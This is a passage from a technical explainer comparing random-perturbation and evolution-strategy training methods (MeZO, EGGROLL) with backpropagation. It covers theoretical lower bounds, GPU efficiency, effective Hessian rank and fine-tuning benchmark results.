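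Nesterov tested the prediction on a quadratic function that is hard for gradient methods. To reach the highest accuracy in the test, gradient descent took 7,654 steps, and random search took about 31,000 blocks of d steps each, or about 4d times as many steps. Nesterov suggests that the extra factor of four comes from the cautious learning rate, which has a four in its denominator.

These are upper bounds, so they leave room for a cleverer method. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that for one broad class of problems there is none. At each of k steps, a method receives a random example and may measure the loss on that example at m points of its choice. The solution lies in a ball of radius R, and the gradients have a typical length of G. With exact gradients, the achievable error is of order

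RG/√k

With loss values alone, no method can guarantee an error of lower order than

RG√d/√(mk)

once k is at least d, as long as m is no larger than d. The proof needs only linear losses, the simplest kind there is. Averaged random perturbation achieves this rate up to a constant factor when the loss is smooth, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant for the class as a whole. The bound depends on m and k only through their product, the total number of measurements. Any method in this setting therefore faces the same trade between population size and number of steps. With m close to d, the exact-gradient rate returns.

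Duchi and colleagues also show why both measurements in a pair should use the same examples. The number of examples needed grows as d² in the worst case when each random example can be measured at only one point, but only as d when each can be measured at two.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied measurements that each carry their own independent noise, with variance σ². They considered strongly convex losses, which curve upward at no less than some fixed rate in every direction. After T measurements, the best possible worst-case error is at least of order

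√(dσ²/T)

With noisy gradients, the error falls as 1/T, so reducing it tenfold takes 10 times as many gradients, compared with 100 times as many loss measurements. This gap widens with the accuracy required. The bound for loss measurements describes settings such as physical experiments, where nobody can repeat a measurement under identical random conditions. Jamieson and colleagues warn against comparing it with results for pairs of measurements that share their noise, so it does not apply to the two-point estimator on a shared batch, where much of the noise cancels.

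Exact loss values do not remove the disadvantage. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) shows this for deterministic methods with unlimited memory and computing power. For convex losses that may have kinks, and a target error of order 1/√d, methods that use only exact loss values need at least on the order of d²/log d evaluations, while about d suffice with gradients. A method from 1996 matches the new lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and a formal version in Lean verifies the lower bound.

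Each hard loss in Kerger's proof is the maximum of d/2 linear functions, each with d/2 unknown slopes, so there are d²/4 unknown numbers. An imaginary opponent answers the evaluations without choosing a loss in advance. Each answer either removes one dimension from the set of slopes still possible for one linear function or slightly trims several of these sets. Until the method has made about d²/log d evaluations, two losses remain that fit every answer but have minimizers far apart, and no single output is good for both. A gradient would instead reveal all the slopes of one linear function at once.

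These lower bounds all apply to the hardest loss in a class. A transformer's loss may be easier, especially if it is nearly flat in most directions. A method has to exploit such structure to beat the factor of d, because no way of choosing where to measure the loss beats it for every loss in the class.

### Orthogonal, reused and corrected directions

Independent random directions overlap, which seems wasteful. If the n directions are orthogonal instead, the estimate is, up to a constant, the projection of the gradient onto the random n-dimensional space they span. On average, this projection keeps n/d of the gradient's squared length. The progress per update rises from n/(n + d + 1) to n/d, and the compute ratio becomes (2/3)d.

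For 1,000 perturbations of a billion weights, these fractions differ by about one part in a million, because random directions in so many dimensions are already almost orthogonal. Orthogonal directions help noticeably only when n is a sizeable fraction of d. At n = d, they recover the whole gradient, while independent directions give an estimate with a cosine of 0.71 with the true gradient. Gressmann and colleagues note that using a full set of orthogonal directions amounts to ordinary gradient descent in rotated coordinates.

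This explains why structured directions look much better in some papers. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) finds Gaussian perturbations less accurate than interpolation for the same number of samples. Interpolation fits a linear function to the measured losses, much as we solved for the gradient from several slopes in the three-weight example, and a complete fit needs about d measurements. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives the number of samples each method needs for reliable descent, though for the random methods the guarantee at each step holds only with some probability. When d is small enough that d measurements per step are practical, finite differences or interpolation may well be the better choice.

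Reusing the same n directions throughout training reduces the dimension of the search from d to n, but it also confines the weights to an n-dimensional slice of the full space, where the loss may have no good minimum. Gressmann and colleagues compared fixed directions with directions redrawn at each step, using 250 in each case. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a convolutional network reached 37.2% accuracy with fixed directions, 54.6% with redrawn directions, and 81.4% with ordinary gradient descent. In a network with about 122,000 weights, reaching 90% of the accuracy of gradient descent took 10,000 redrawn directions. The formula above gives a cosine of about 0.28 for that many directions, so training can get fairly close to its usual result with a rough gradient, but even that took nearly a tenth as many directions as weights.

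A control variate is a correction that removes predictable noise from an estimate. Suppose that the program knows the exact gradient g(w₀) at an earlier point w₀. It can apply the same perturbations at w and at w₀ and compute

ĝ(w) − ĝ(w₀) + g(w₀)

The average is still g(w), but the squared error is now (d + 1)/n times ‖g(w) − g(w₀)‖² instead of ‖g(w)‖². The noise is small as long as the gradient has hardly changed since w₀. But computing g(w₀) takes either d measurements or a backward pass, and estimating it from a few perturbations brings the noise back. The program must also run extra forward passes at w₀, and it needs a new reference point once the weights have moved away.

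Panchal and colleagues tested a method of this kind called SVRG (stochastic variance-reduced gradient), which uses perturbations for the reference gradient too. It raised the accuracy of zeroth-order fine-tuning by about 4 to 11 points in many settings but worsened results on the mathematics problems. When they examined that failure with the forward gradient, they found that the slopes at the current and earlier weights were almost equal, so the correction did little. The reference gradient, refreshed only every five epochs, was very large and noisy, and it dominated the updates for many steps.

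Chaubard and colleagues reduced the factor of d by measuring several losses in each trial. They split a language model into N experts of equal size, each with its own loss. The slope for one expert then contains noise only from that expert's d/N weights, which reduces the relative squared error to about 1/N of what a single summed loss would give. With four experts, they measured a reduction of 4.02 times, where their theory predicted 4.00. The experts must be trained without any shared computation, so they cannot learn common internal representations. An ordinary transformer's loss depends on all its weights together and does not split this way.

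### Does ES use more than the gradient?

Supporters of evolution strategies (ES) might object that cosine similarity with the exact gradient is not a fair measure of an ES update's quality. The average ES update is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which could reflect features of the landscape that the exact slope at one point misses.

Sarkar and colleagues studied when the average ES update differs from the ordinary gradient. A Gaussian vector with d entries has a length close to √d, so a perturbation εz moves the weights by about ε√d. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√d as the model grows, this distance goes to zero. The perturbed networks then all lie in a region where the loss is almost linear, and smoothing doesn't change a linear loss. They prove that the average ES update converges to the ordinary gradient in this case, with an error of order ε√d when the gradient changes at a bounded rate.

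The theorem allows jumps in the loss, as long as the gradient is well behaved within some fixed distance of the current weights. It also requires that the loss grow no faster than a polynomial, and that the lengths of the weight vector and the gradient stay bounded as d increases. Scaling the network suitably can ensure the last condition.

A small example shows what happens at larger noise levels. Take the loss

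L(w) = w₁ + w₁‖w‖²

at the point w = 0, where its slope in w₁ is 1. The average ES update has a slope of 1 + ε²(d + 2) instead. For a billion weights, the outcome depends on ε as follows:

- With ε = 10⁻⁶, well below 1/√d, the slope is 1.001. ES follows the ordinary gradient.
- With ε = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 1/√d, the slope is 2. The cubic part of the loss now contributes as much as the gradient.
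- With ε = 10⁻³, the slope is 1,001, and the true gradient is a negligible part of the update.

Sarkar and colleagues call these three regimes linearisation, critical and divergence. In the critical regime, the update also depends on third and higher odd-order derivatives. Second derivatives have no effect because z and −z are equally likely and their contributions cancel. When ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, the extra term can grow without limit as the model grows, even for smooth cubic losses with bounded coefficients. ES can therefore respond to more than the gradient, but only in a narrow range of noise levels before the additional terms dominate. Low-rank perturbations, even rank-one, also give the ordinary gradient in the limit, though the proof requires a smoother loss and stricter limits on the noise.

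The theorem describes the average over all possible perturbations, in effect an infinite population, and does not reduce the number of samples needed to approach that average. In the linearisation regime, the average is the gradient, so the error is still about d/n.

A larger ε does not help with the sampling either. Let z be a perturbation with entries of plus or minus one, s the slope measured along it, and u the average of sz, which is the update ES would make with an infinite population. Each estimate sz has squared length s²d. Since the entries of z are uncorrelated and have variance one, ‖u‖² is at most the average of s². The relative squared error around u from n perturbations is therefore at least (d − 1)/n for any loss and any ε, with equality when s is linear in z. Any nonlinear part of s adds noise without adding to u, so a loss that is far from linear requires more perturbations.

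## Can GPU parallelism make up the difference?

Random perturbations are easy to spread over many GPUs because no trial depends on the result of another. In the billion-weight example, the 1,000 perturbation pairs that take 2.8 hours on one GPU would take 10 seconds on 1,000 GPUs. Adding GPUs shortens training but doesn't reduce the total compute.

### Exchanging seeds and scores

A random number generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Salimans and colleagues used this to avoid sending perturbations between machines. Every machine has the seeds of all the others, so it only needs to send the score of its own perturbation. Each machine then rebuilds everyone's perturbations, weights them by their scores, and applies the same update to its own copy of the model.

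A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. With 80 times as many cores, training was about 66 times as fast, so total processor time rose from about 200 core-hours to 240.

The scores take up very little space. Sarkar and colleagues record only which network in each mirrored pair did better, or that they tied, and pack five such results into one byte. A population of 1,048,576 produces about 105 kilobytes of scores per update, whatever the size of the model. By comparison, the gradient of a billion-weight model takes up 2 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

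Rebuilding the perturbations limits how far this can go, because each machine has to add up all n of them, however many machines there are. That takes at least 2dn FLOPs, while evaluating one pair on T tokens takes 4dT. If each machine evaluates one pair, rebuilding takes more compute than evaluation when n exceeds 2T, or 2,000 machines at 1,000 tokens per perturbation. Salimans and colleagues kept this step short by reading perturbations from a large block of noise that each machine generated at the start. For larger networks or many more machines, they suggest that each machine perturb only some of the weights. The machines could also divide the weights among themselves for the update, but they would then have to send each other the new weights, so network traffic would again grow with the size of the model.

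### Backpropagation on many GPUs

Backpropagation runs in parallel too. In data-parallel training, each GPU computes an exact gradient on its share of the batch, and the GPUs then average their gradients. With the usual averaging method, each GPU sends nearly twice as much data as the gradient contains, or about 4 gigabytes for a billion weights. NVIDIA lists a network bandwidth of 0.8 terabytes per second for a server with eight of its B200 GPUs, or 100 gigabytes per second per GPU. If half of that is for sending, the exchange takes about 0.08 seconds.

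The exact gradient in the example takes 15 seconds on one GPU. On 64 GPUs it takes 0.23 seconds, and the program can send one layer's gradients while it computes the next layer's, so much of the communication adds no time. On 1,000 GPUs the arithmetic takes only 0.015 seconds, so the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting for the network. Random perturbation avoids this bottleneck because the GPUs exchange only seeds and scores, which is an advantage on slow connections.

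Engineers can keep more GPUs busy by using larger batches, but beyond the critical batch size, additional examples mostly refine a gradient that is already accurate enough, and the model learns less per token. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured this limit for the language models OLMo 1B and 7B. They trained copies of saved checkpoints with different batch sizes for two billion tokens each, and looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. The limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off near 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens, for both models.

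The limit for a whole run depends mainly on the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier experiments, which puts the critical batch size at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. For the billion-weight model's 20 billion tokens, this gives 1.6 million tokens, or about 390 sequences of 4,096 tokens. With one sequence per GPU, 390 GPUs could complete the three-and-a-half-day run in about half an hour under ideal conditions, with 13 minutes for arithmetic and 17 for exchanging gradients.

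Perturbation training can use far more GPUs than backpropagation before the gains run out, but only because its gradient estimates are so noisy. Extra examples and extra perturbations both reduce noise. Backpropagation gains little from more than a few hundred sequences, while a perturbation method keeps gaining until the number of perturbations approaches the number of weights. With one perturbation pair per GPU, a billion GPUs could match one exact update in 20 seconds by making two 10-second updates.

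### Why separate weight matrices slow down a GPU

Although we have assumed equal speeds so far, a GPU often runs a perturbed network more slowly than an ordinary one, because GPUs multiply numbers much faster than they can fetch them from memory. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs a program performs for each byte it moves. When this ratio is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives.

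NVIDIA lists a speed of 36 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second for eight B200 GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic. That figure assumes a feature that skips zeros. Ordinary multiplication runs at half that speed, which is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second for each GPU. NVIDIA also lists a total memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, or 8 terabytes per second for each GPU. To run at full speed, a B200 therefore needs to do about 281 FLOPs for each byte it moves to or from memory.

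A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a matrix of 16.8 million weights, which takes up 33.6 megabytes. Processing one token takes 33.6 million FLOPs, or almost exactly one FLOP per byte. Reading the matrix takes 4.2 microseconds and the arithmetic takes only 0.015, so the GPU runs at 0.4% of its peak speed.

Ordinary inference avoids the problem by processing many tokens with the same matrix. For T tokens and a layer of width m, Sarkar and colleagues give the intensity as

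Tm / (2T + m)

| Tokens that share one matrix | FLOPs per byte | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 32 | 11% |
| 326 | 281 | 100% |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 100% |

With ordinary full-rank perturbations, every network in the population has its own weight matrix. If 1,024 networks each process one token, the GPU must read 1,024 different matrices, or 34 gigabytes for this one layer, which takes 4.3 milliseconds. If all 1,024 tokens used the same matrix, the layer would take 0.015 milliseconds, about 281 times faster.

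Long sequences reduce the problem. A model can process all the tokens in a training text in parallel, so 2,048 tokens are enough to keep the GPU busy even if only one network uses each matrix. The arithmetic then takes about 31 microseconds. Reading the original weights and writing the perturbed copy adds about 8 microseconds, plus the time to generate the noise.

Keeping the GPU busy is harder when generating text, because the model produces one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. Each perturbed network has to generate about 326 texts at once to keep a B200 fully busy. Sarkar and colleagues note that Qiu and colleagues used a small population and generated hundreds of texts for each perturbation. This uses the hardware well, but most of the compute goes into measuring a few slopes more accurately instead of measuring more slopes.

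### How EGGROLL shares the multiplication

Sarkar and colleagues designed a method called EGGROLL to run many different perturbations at nearly the speed of ordinary inference. It builds each perturbation from two thin matrices. For a layer with an m × m weight matrix W, network i draws two random matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ, each with m rows and r columns, and uses the perturbation

Eᵢ = AᵢBᵢᵀ / √r

Dividing by √r keeps the variance of each entry at one. Usually r is 1, so Aᵢ and Bᵢ are vectors. For the layer above, a perturbation then consists of 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the perturbations for 1,024 networks take 17 megabytes instead of 34 gigabytes.

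The program never has to build the perturbed matrix. If xᵢ is the input to the layer in network i, the output is

(W + εEᵢ)xᵢ = Wxᵢ + (ε/√r) Aᵢ(Bᵢᵀxᵢ)

The product Wxᵢ uses the same W for every network, so the GPU can compute it for the whole population in one large matrix multiplication. Only the small correction differs between networks. At rank one, this correction is the vector Aᵢ multiplied by the single number Bᵢᵀxᵢ.

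For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let x = (2, 1), A = (1, −1), B = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1. The shared product is Wx = (4, 10). Since B·x = 3, the correction is 0.1 × 3 × (1, −1) = (0.3, −0.3), and the output is (4.3, 9.7). The full perturbed matrix has rows (1.1, 2.1) and (2.9, 3.9), and multiplying it by x gives the same result.

In a layer of width 4,096, the rank-one correction adds about 0.06% to the FLOPs. It also moves some extra data, which raises the number of tokens needed to reach full speed on a B200 from about 326 to about 387. But with the correction, each token can have its own perturbation.

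After the forward passes, the machines exchange scores and rebuild the thin matrices from their seeds. The update is proportional to the sum of the perturbations, each multiplied by its score fᵢ. At rank one this is

Σᵢ fᵢAᵢBᵢᵀ

The program stacks the vectors fᵢAᵢ into one matrix and the vectors Bᵢ into another, then computes the whole sum as a single matrix multiplication. This takes as many FLOPs as running each network on one token. If each network processes 100 tokens, as in EGGROLL's pretraining experiments, the update adds about 1% to the compute.

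Although each perturbation in EGGROLL has low rank, the update usually does not, because it sums many perturbations. A sum of n rank-one matrices can have rank up to n, so 4,096 perturbations are enough for a full-rank update to this layer. Methods that train a fixed low-rank adapter, by contrast, can make only low-rank changes to the weights, however large the population is.

Low-rank perturbations take less compute to apply than full-rank ones, but they are no more informative. For one m × m matrix and Gaussian rank-one perturbations, the estimate's average squared length is (m + 2)² times the gradient's. For full-rank perturbations, the factor is m² + 2. At a width of 4,096, these factors differ by 0.1%, so EGGROLL needs about the same number of perturbations as ordinary ES.

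### How fast EGGROLL runs

Sarkar and colleagues measured throughput up to 91% of that of pure batch inference, and about a hundred times that of ordinary ES. They tested a linear model of width 8,192 in 16-bit arithmetic, with batches of up to 1,024, on one GPU equivalent to an H100. They generated the noise beforehand, so the 91% figure excludes the time spent producing it. Their software normally generates noise during the forward pass, which is slower, but storing it in advance is practical because thin matrices need little memory.

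The hundredfold gain is plausible because an H100 has to do about 300 FLOPs per byte read from memory to run at full speed, and ordinary ES with one token per network can fall short of that speed by up to a factor of 300. The gain is much smaller when each network processes a long text, since full-rank perturbations already run fairly efficiently in that case.

Narrow layers benefit less. With one token per network and two bytes per number, the arithmetic intensity of rank-one EGGROLL is at most about a quarter of the layer's width, so a B200 cannot reach full speed on layers narrower than about 1,100. Sarkar and colleagues report 10 million tokens per second on one H100 for a language model of width 256 that uses 8-bit integers. The model has about 4.9 million weights by the formula in their paper, so the forward passes take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 5% of the GPU's peak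 for 8-bit integers.

Fast inference does not offset the compute that a large population needs. In the pretraining experiments, the largest population still took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation baseline. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for an earlier method, which gives all the networks in a batch one shared full-rank perturbation and flips the signs of its entries in a different random pattern for each network. This takes two large matrix multiplications instead of one, and it let a single GPU do the work of at least 40 processor cores at a quarter of the price. On small image classifiers, ES learned about as much from each update as backpropagation did, but each update took about 60 times as much compute.

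### Generating full-rank noise inside the multiplication

Programmers can also keep full-rank perturbations without storing them. EvoX, a software library for evolutionary computation, includes GPU programs that do this. A GPU multiplies large matrices in small tiles. For each tile, the program loads the shared weights, generates the noise from the network's seed and each weight's position, and adds the noise to the weights in registers, the fast storage next to the arithmetic units. It multiplies the perturbed tile by the input and discards the tile. To compute the update, a second program regenerates the noise, multiplies each network's noise by that network's score, and sums the results.

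This removes the need for the example's 34 gigabytes of perturbed matrices, but the GPU still has to generate a random number for every weight in every network. EvoX uses uniform noise because it takes less work to generate than Gaussian noise, and describes the code as a performance demonstration.

Suppose that generating a random number takes only 20 simple operations. Generating the noise for a layer of width 4,096 in 1,024 networks then takes 3.4 × 10¹¹ operations. The B200's general-purpose units perform about 75 × 10¹² operations per second, so this takes roughly 4.6 milliseconds. Reading the perturbed matrices from memory would take 4.3 milliseconds, so with one token per network, the method saves memory but hardly any time.

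Reusing the same noise for more tokens helps, but for a layer of this width, the EvoX program generates the noise again for every block of 64 inputs. Multiplying 64 tokens per network takes about 1 millisecond at the GPU's peak speed, so under the same assumption, generating the noise would still take most of the time. EGGROLL avoids this problem because it needs only 8,192 random numbers per network.

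### A separate perturbation for every sequence

EGGROLL allows a stronger argument for random perturbations. Training has to process many sequences anyway. If each sequence can have its own perturbation with almost no extra compute, running a batch of B sequences forward twice yields B slopes. Testing a population of B perturbations then seems to take no more compute than testing one.

We can test this by including the differences between sequences in the calculation. Let gᵢ be the exact gradient for sequence i, and g the average over all possible sequences. The gradient noise scale s measures how much they differ:

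s = E‖gᵢ − g‖² / ‖g‖²

The average squared length of gᵢ is then (1 + s)‖g‖². With a separate Gaussian perturbation for each sequence, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/B) Σᵢ (zᵢ·gᵢ) zᵢ

Each term averages to g. Its average squared length is d + 2 times that of gᵢ, or (d + 2)(1 + s)‖g‖². The B terms are independent, so the relative squared error is

E‖ĝ − g‖² / ‖g‖² = [(d + 2)(1 + s) − 1] / B ≈ (d + 2)(1 + s) / B

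Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022) derived the same result for a single weight matrix in *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*. They noted that separate weight perturbations prevent a GPU from batching the multiplications, which is the problem EGGROLL solves.

The exact gradient of the same batch has a relative squared error of s/B. Both errors shrink as the batch grows, but the perturbation error starts out at least d times as large.

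To compare the compute, we can count how many sequences each method needs to match the progress of one step along g. By the inequality used earlier for the progress of a noisy step, an update achieves a fraction 1/(1 + relative squared error) of that progress. The number of sequences is therefore

backpropagation: B + s

separate perturbations: B + (d + 2)(1 + s) − 1 ≈ B + d(1 + s)

Suppose that backpropagation uses a batch of s sequences, a common compromise between speed and efficiency, and that the perturbation method uses any batch much smaller than d. A mirrored pair takes two thirds of the compute of an exact gradient on the same sequence. For a billion weights, this gives:

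| Noise scale s | Sequences with backpropagation | Sequences with separate perturbations | Compute relative to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 billion | 667 million |
| 10 | 20 | 11 billion | 367 million |
| 100 | 200 | 101 billion | 337 million |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 4.1 trillion | 333 million |

The factor of d survives, with a constant between one third and two thirds. Smaller batches for backpropagation move the constant toward two thirds.

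For the same compute, using separate perturbations speeds up training by a factor of (B + s)/(1 + s) over using one perturbation for the whole batch, as long as B is much smaller than d. With a batch of 100 sequences, the gain is about 50 times when s = 1. It falls to about two times when s = 100, because a slope measured on one sequence then gives little information about the average gradient.

Larger batches make perturbation look better, because under the formula most of the sequences in a very large batch are redundant for backpropagation. With s = 10 and 4,096 sequences, the compute ratio falls to 1.8 million. But the formula probably overstates this redundancy. Merrill and colleagues found that the measured noise scale of the OLMo models was several orders of magnitude below their critical batch size, so batches that look wasteful by the formula still trained the models efficiently.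 They point out that the link between the two quantities assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in all directions. The factor of d also assumes equal curvature.

The amount of training data also limits how many slopes can be measured without extra forward passes. The billion-weight model trains on 20 billion tokens, or about 4.9 million sequences of 4,096 tokens. With one perturbation per sequence, the run would measure 4.9 million slopes, one for every 205 weights. Under the equal-curvature assumption, all these slopes together would achieve less than 0.5% of the progress of one noise-free gradient step, while backpropagation would make 20,000 updates from the same data. Shorter sequences would yield more slopes, but each would come from less text and be noisier. Several perturbations could share a sequence, but each would need its own forward passes.

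## Why can fine-tuning succeed with a handful of perturbations?

If the equal-curvature formula held for fine-tuning, MeZO should have failed. Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to fine-tune OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, for 20,000 steps with one perturbation pair each. They also fine-tuned it using backpropagation and Adam for 625 steps. By the formula, matching 625 exact-gradient steps would take about eight trillion perturbation steps. MeZO took only 32 times as many steps as Adam, and on six of eleven tasks it scored higher than Adam or within one point of it.

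### Replacing the number of weights with the effective rank

To drop the assumption of equal curvature, let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions, and λ is the largest. If H hardly changes over one step, then

L(w − ηĝ) ≈ L(w) − η g·ĝ + (η²/2) ĝᵀHĝ

The last term is the overshoot. For n Gaussian perturbations, its size depends on the average

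E[ĝᵀHĝ] = gᵀHg + (‖g‖² tr(H) + gᵀHg)/n

Here tr(H), the trace, is the sum of all d curvatures. It appears because the noise in the estimate spreads evenly over all directions. Dividing the trace by the largest curvature gives the effective rank:

r = tr(H)/λ

Since gᵀHg is at most λ‖g‖², we get the earlier bound again, but with r where d used to be:

expected decrease ≥ [η − (λη²/2)(1 + (r + 1)/n)] ‖g‖²

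compute ratio ≈ (2/3)(n + r + 1)

Suppose a billion-weight model has 100 directions with curvature 1 and the loss is flat in all the others. The trace is then 100, and so is r. A perturbation step still moves almost entirely in flat directions, and its cosine with the gradient is still about 0.00003. But movement in those directions doesn't change the loss, so the program can take much larger steps before the noise does harm.

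| Perturbations per update | Compute ratio, r = 100 | Compute ratio, r = 10,000 | Compute ratio, equal curvature (r = 1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 6,668 | 667 million |
| 30 | 87 | 6,687 | 667 million |
| 1,000 | 734 | 7,334 | 667 million |

Even with an effective rank of 100, backpropagation needs 68 times less compute. A low effective rank r also makes large populations wasteful, because once the number of perturbations n exceeds r, the remaining noise does little harm. Malladi and colleagues compared population sizes on RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million weights, using a fixed budget of 10,000 forward passes. With 1 perturbation per step, accuracy was 89.6% on SST-2, a test of whether a model can tell if a film review is positive, and 66.7% on TREC, a test of sorting questions by topic. With 16 perturbations per step, accuracy was 90.4% on SST-2 and 62.8% on TREC.

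### What the theorem assumes

Malladi and colleagues prove a precise version of this argument for perturbations of fixed length √d. They compare MeZO with stochastic gradient descent, which uses exact gradients on random batches. If MeZO's learning rate is smaller by a factor of order r/n, its guaranteed decrease in loss per step is smaller by the same factor.

The proof assumes that a matrix of effective rank at most r bounds the Hessian at every point within a distance of ηdG from the current weights, where G is the length of the largest gradient for any training example. That distance is the farthest one step could move the weights, since the slope along z is at most √d·G and z has length √d. A typical step is about √d times shorter, so the theorem requires low effective rank over a much larger region than training steps normally reach.

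A second result covers a whole training run. It assumes that ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*) for some positive μ, where L* is the lowest possible loss. Training therefore cannot get stuck at a higher loss. The result also assumes that the noise from random batches shrinks as the loss approaches L*. Under these assumptions, the bound on the number of steps is (r/n + 1) times the bound for stochastic gradient descent, up to a constant factor.

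Malladi and colleagues did not measure r, because that would have taken too much compute for a large language model. They relied on studies of other networks, which found that most curvatures are close to zero and only a few are large, and they treated the number of large ones as an upper bound on r. That bound holds only if the small curvatures add up to almost nothing. In the billion-weight example, suppose that each of the other directions has a curvature of 0.00001 instead of zero. A plot of the curvatures would look nearly identical, but the trace would grow by 10,000, which would raise r from 100 to about 10,100 and the compute ratio from 68 to about 6,700.

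### How good is the evidence for a low effective rank?

Direct measurements come mostly from small networks. *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* (2026) estimated the distribution of curvatures for a modified ResNet-18, an image classifier, and found it heavily concentrated at zero. For language models it cites other papers. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) reports that the trace fell during training to far below the number of weights, which it offers as support for the assumption. But a small trace does not by itself show that r is small, because r is the trace divided by the largest curvature. Multiplying the loss by ten, for example, makes the trace ten times as large but leaves r unchanged.

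In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Liang, Song and colleagues propose that the number of sharply curved directions does not grow in proportion to model size. They tested this indirectly and found that small populations of perturbations still yielded improvements in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, but they did not measure the full set of curvatures.

The best evidence at scale comes from training on rewards. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that the gain per update in a model with seven billion weights levelled off at about 30 perturbations. They estimated that the noise was still about 15,000 times as long as the useful part of the update. Nearly all of that noise must therefore lie in directions that hardly affect the model's performance.

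*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains MeZO's success differently, by following the model's predictions instead of its weights. A training step on one example changes the prediction for another by an amount that depends on the inner product of two gradients. Measuring slopes along P random directions preserves such inner products on average, with an error that depends on P and the number of outputs but not on d. In a digit classifier with 29,624 weights, 125 perturbations gave an estimate of how training on a 4 changes the prediction for a 9 that was close to the exact value, with a relative error of about 0.34. For the dissimilar digits 0 and 1, the estimate was still clearly wrong.

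A single perturbation is still inaccurate. With P = 1, the random error in an inner product is at least as large as the product of the two gradients' lengths, so a step also disturbs the predictions for unrelated examples. But the effective rank might be low in small tasks, perhaps because the loss depends on the weights only through the model's outputs. If these outputs change almost linearly with the weights, the loss can curve in at most as many directions as there are outputs that affect it.

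When a task has two labels, the loss for each example depends only on the difference between the two labels' scores. Some of MeZO's experiments used 16 examples per label, so the SST-2 training set has 32 such differences and r could be at most 32. With 1,000 examples, the limit would be 1,000. Pretraining has no useful limit of this kind, because it uses billions of tokens, each with tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Small classification tasks are therefore close to the best case for random perturbation, and success on them is weak evidence about training in general.

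### Why the prompt and the pretrained model matter

MeZO worked only when Malladi and colleagues phrased each task as a prompt. For a film review, the prompt might end with "It was", and the label would depend on whether "great" or "terrible" is the more probable next word. The task then resembles what the model learned in pretraining. Without a prompt, engineers usually add a new output layer with random weights, which must be trained from scratch.

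On RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per label, prompts made the difference between learning and guessing:

| Task | With a prompt | Without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment (2 labels) | 89.6% | 51.9% |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another (3 labels) | 65.1% | 34.8% |
| TREC, question topic (6 labels) | 66.7% | 19.5% |

The theory assumes that the model has, in effect, already trained for many steps on the fine-tuning task, and that by then the loss curves sharply in only a few directions.

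Earlier work had found that a pretrained model can be fine-tuned by training only a small set of numbers, which a fixed map turns into changes to the full weights. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) showed that this can be as effective as training all the weights. Malladi and colleagues cite cases with fewer than 200 such numbers. By contrast, when Gressmann and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch in 250 fixed directions, it reached less than half the accuracy of gradient descent.

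But a model could have a low intrinsic dimension without a low effective rank, or the reverse. A low intrinsic dimension means that a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights contains a good solution, while a low effective rank means that noise outside a few directions does little harm.

### What MeZO achieved in 2023

MeZO generates each perturbation from a random seed and regenerates it when needed instead of storing it, which keeps memory use at the level of inference. Anyone with the original model can also rebuild the fine-tuned weights from the seed and the measured slopes. For a model with 66 billion weights, the seed and 20,000 slopes take up less than 0.1 megabytes.

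Malladi and colleagues used 1,000 training examples per task for OPT-13B. The table gives accuracy, or a word-overlap score for SQuAD and DROP, where the model writes out its answer.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | MeZO, all weights (20,000 steps) | Adam (625 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| RTE | 59.6 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| CB | 46.4 | 67.9 | 83.9 |
| BoolQ | 59.0 | 67.6 | 77.1 |
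| WSC | 38.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| WIC | 55.0 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| MultiRC | 46.9 | 60.1 | 71.1 |
| COPA | 80.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| ReCoRD | 81.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| SQuAD | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| DROP | 14.6 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| Average | 53.3 | 69.4 | 72.5 |

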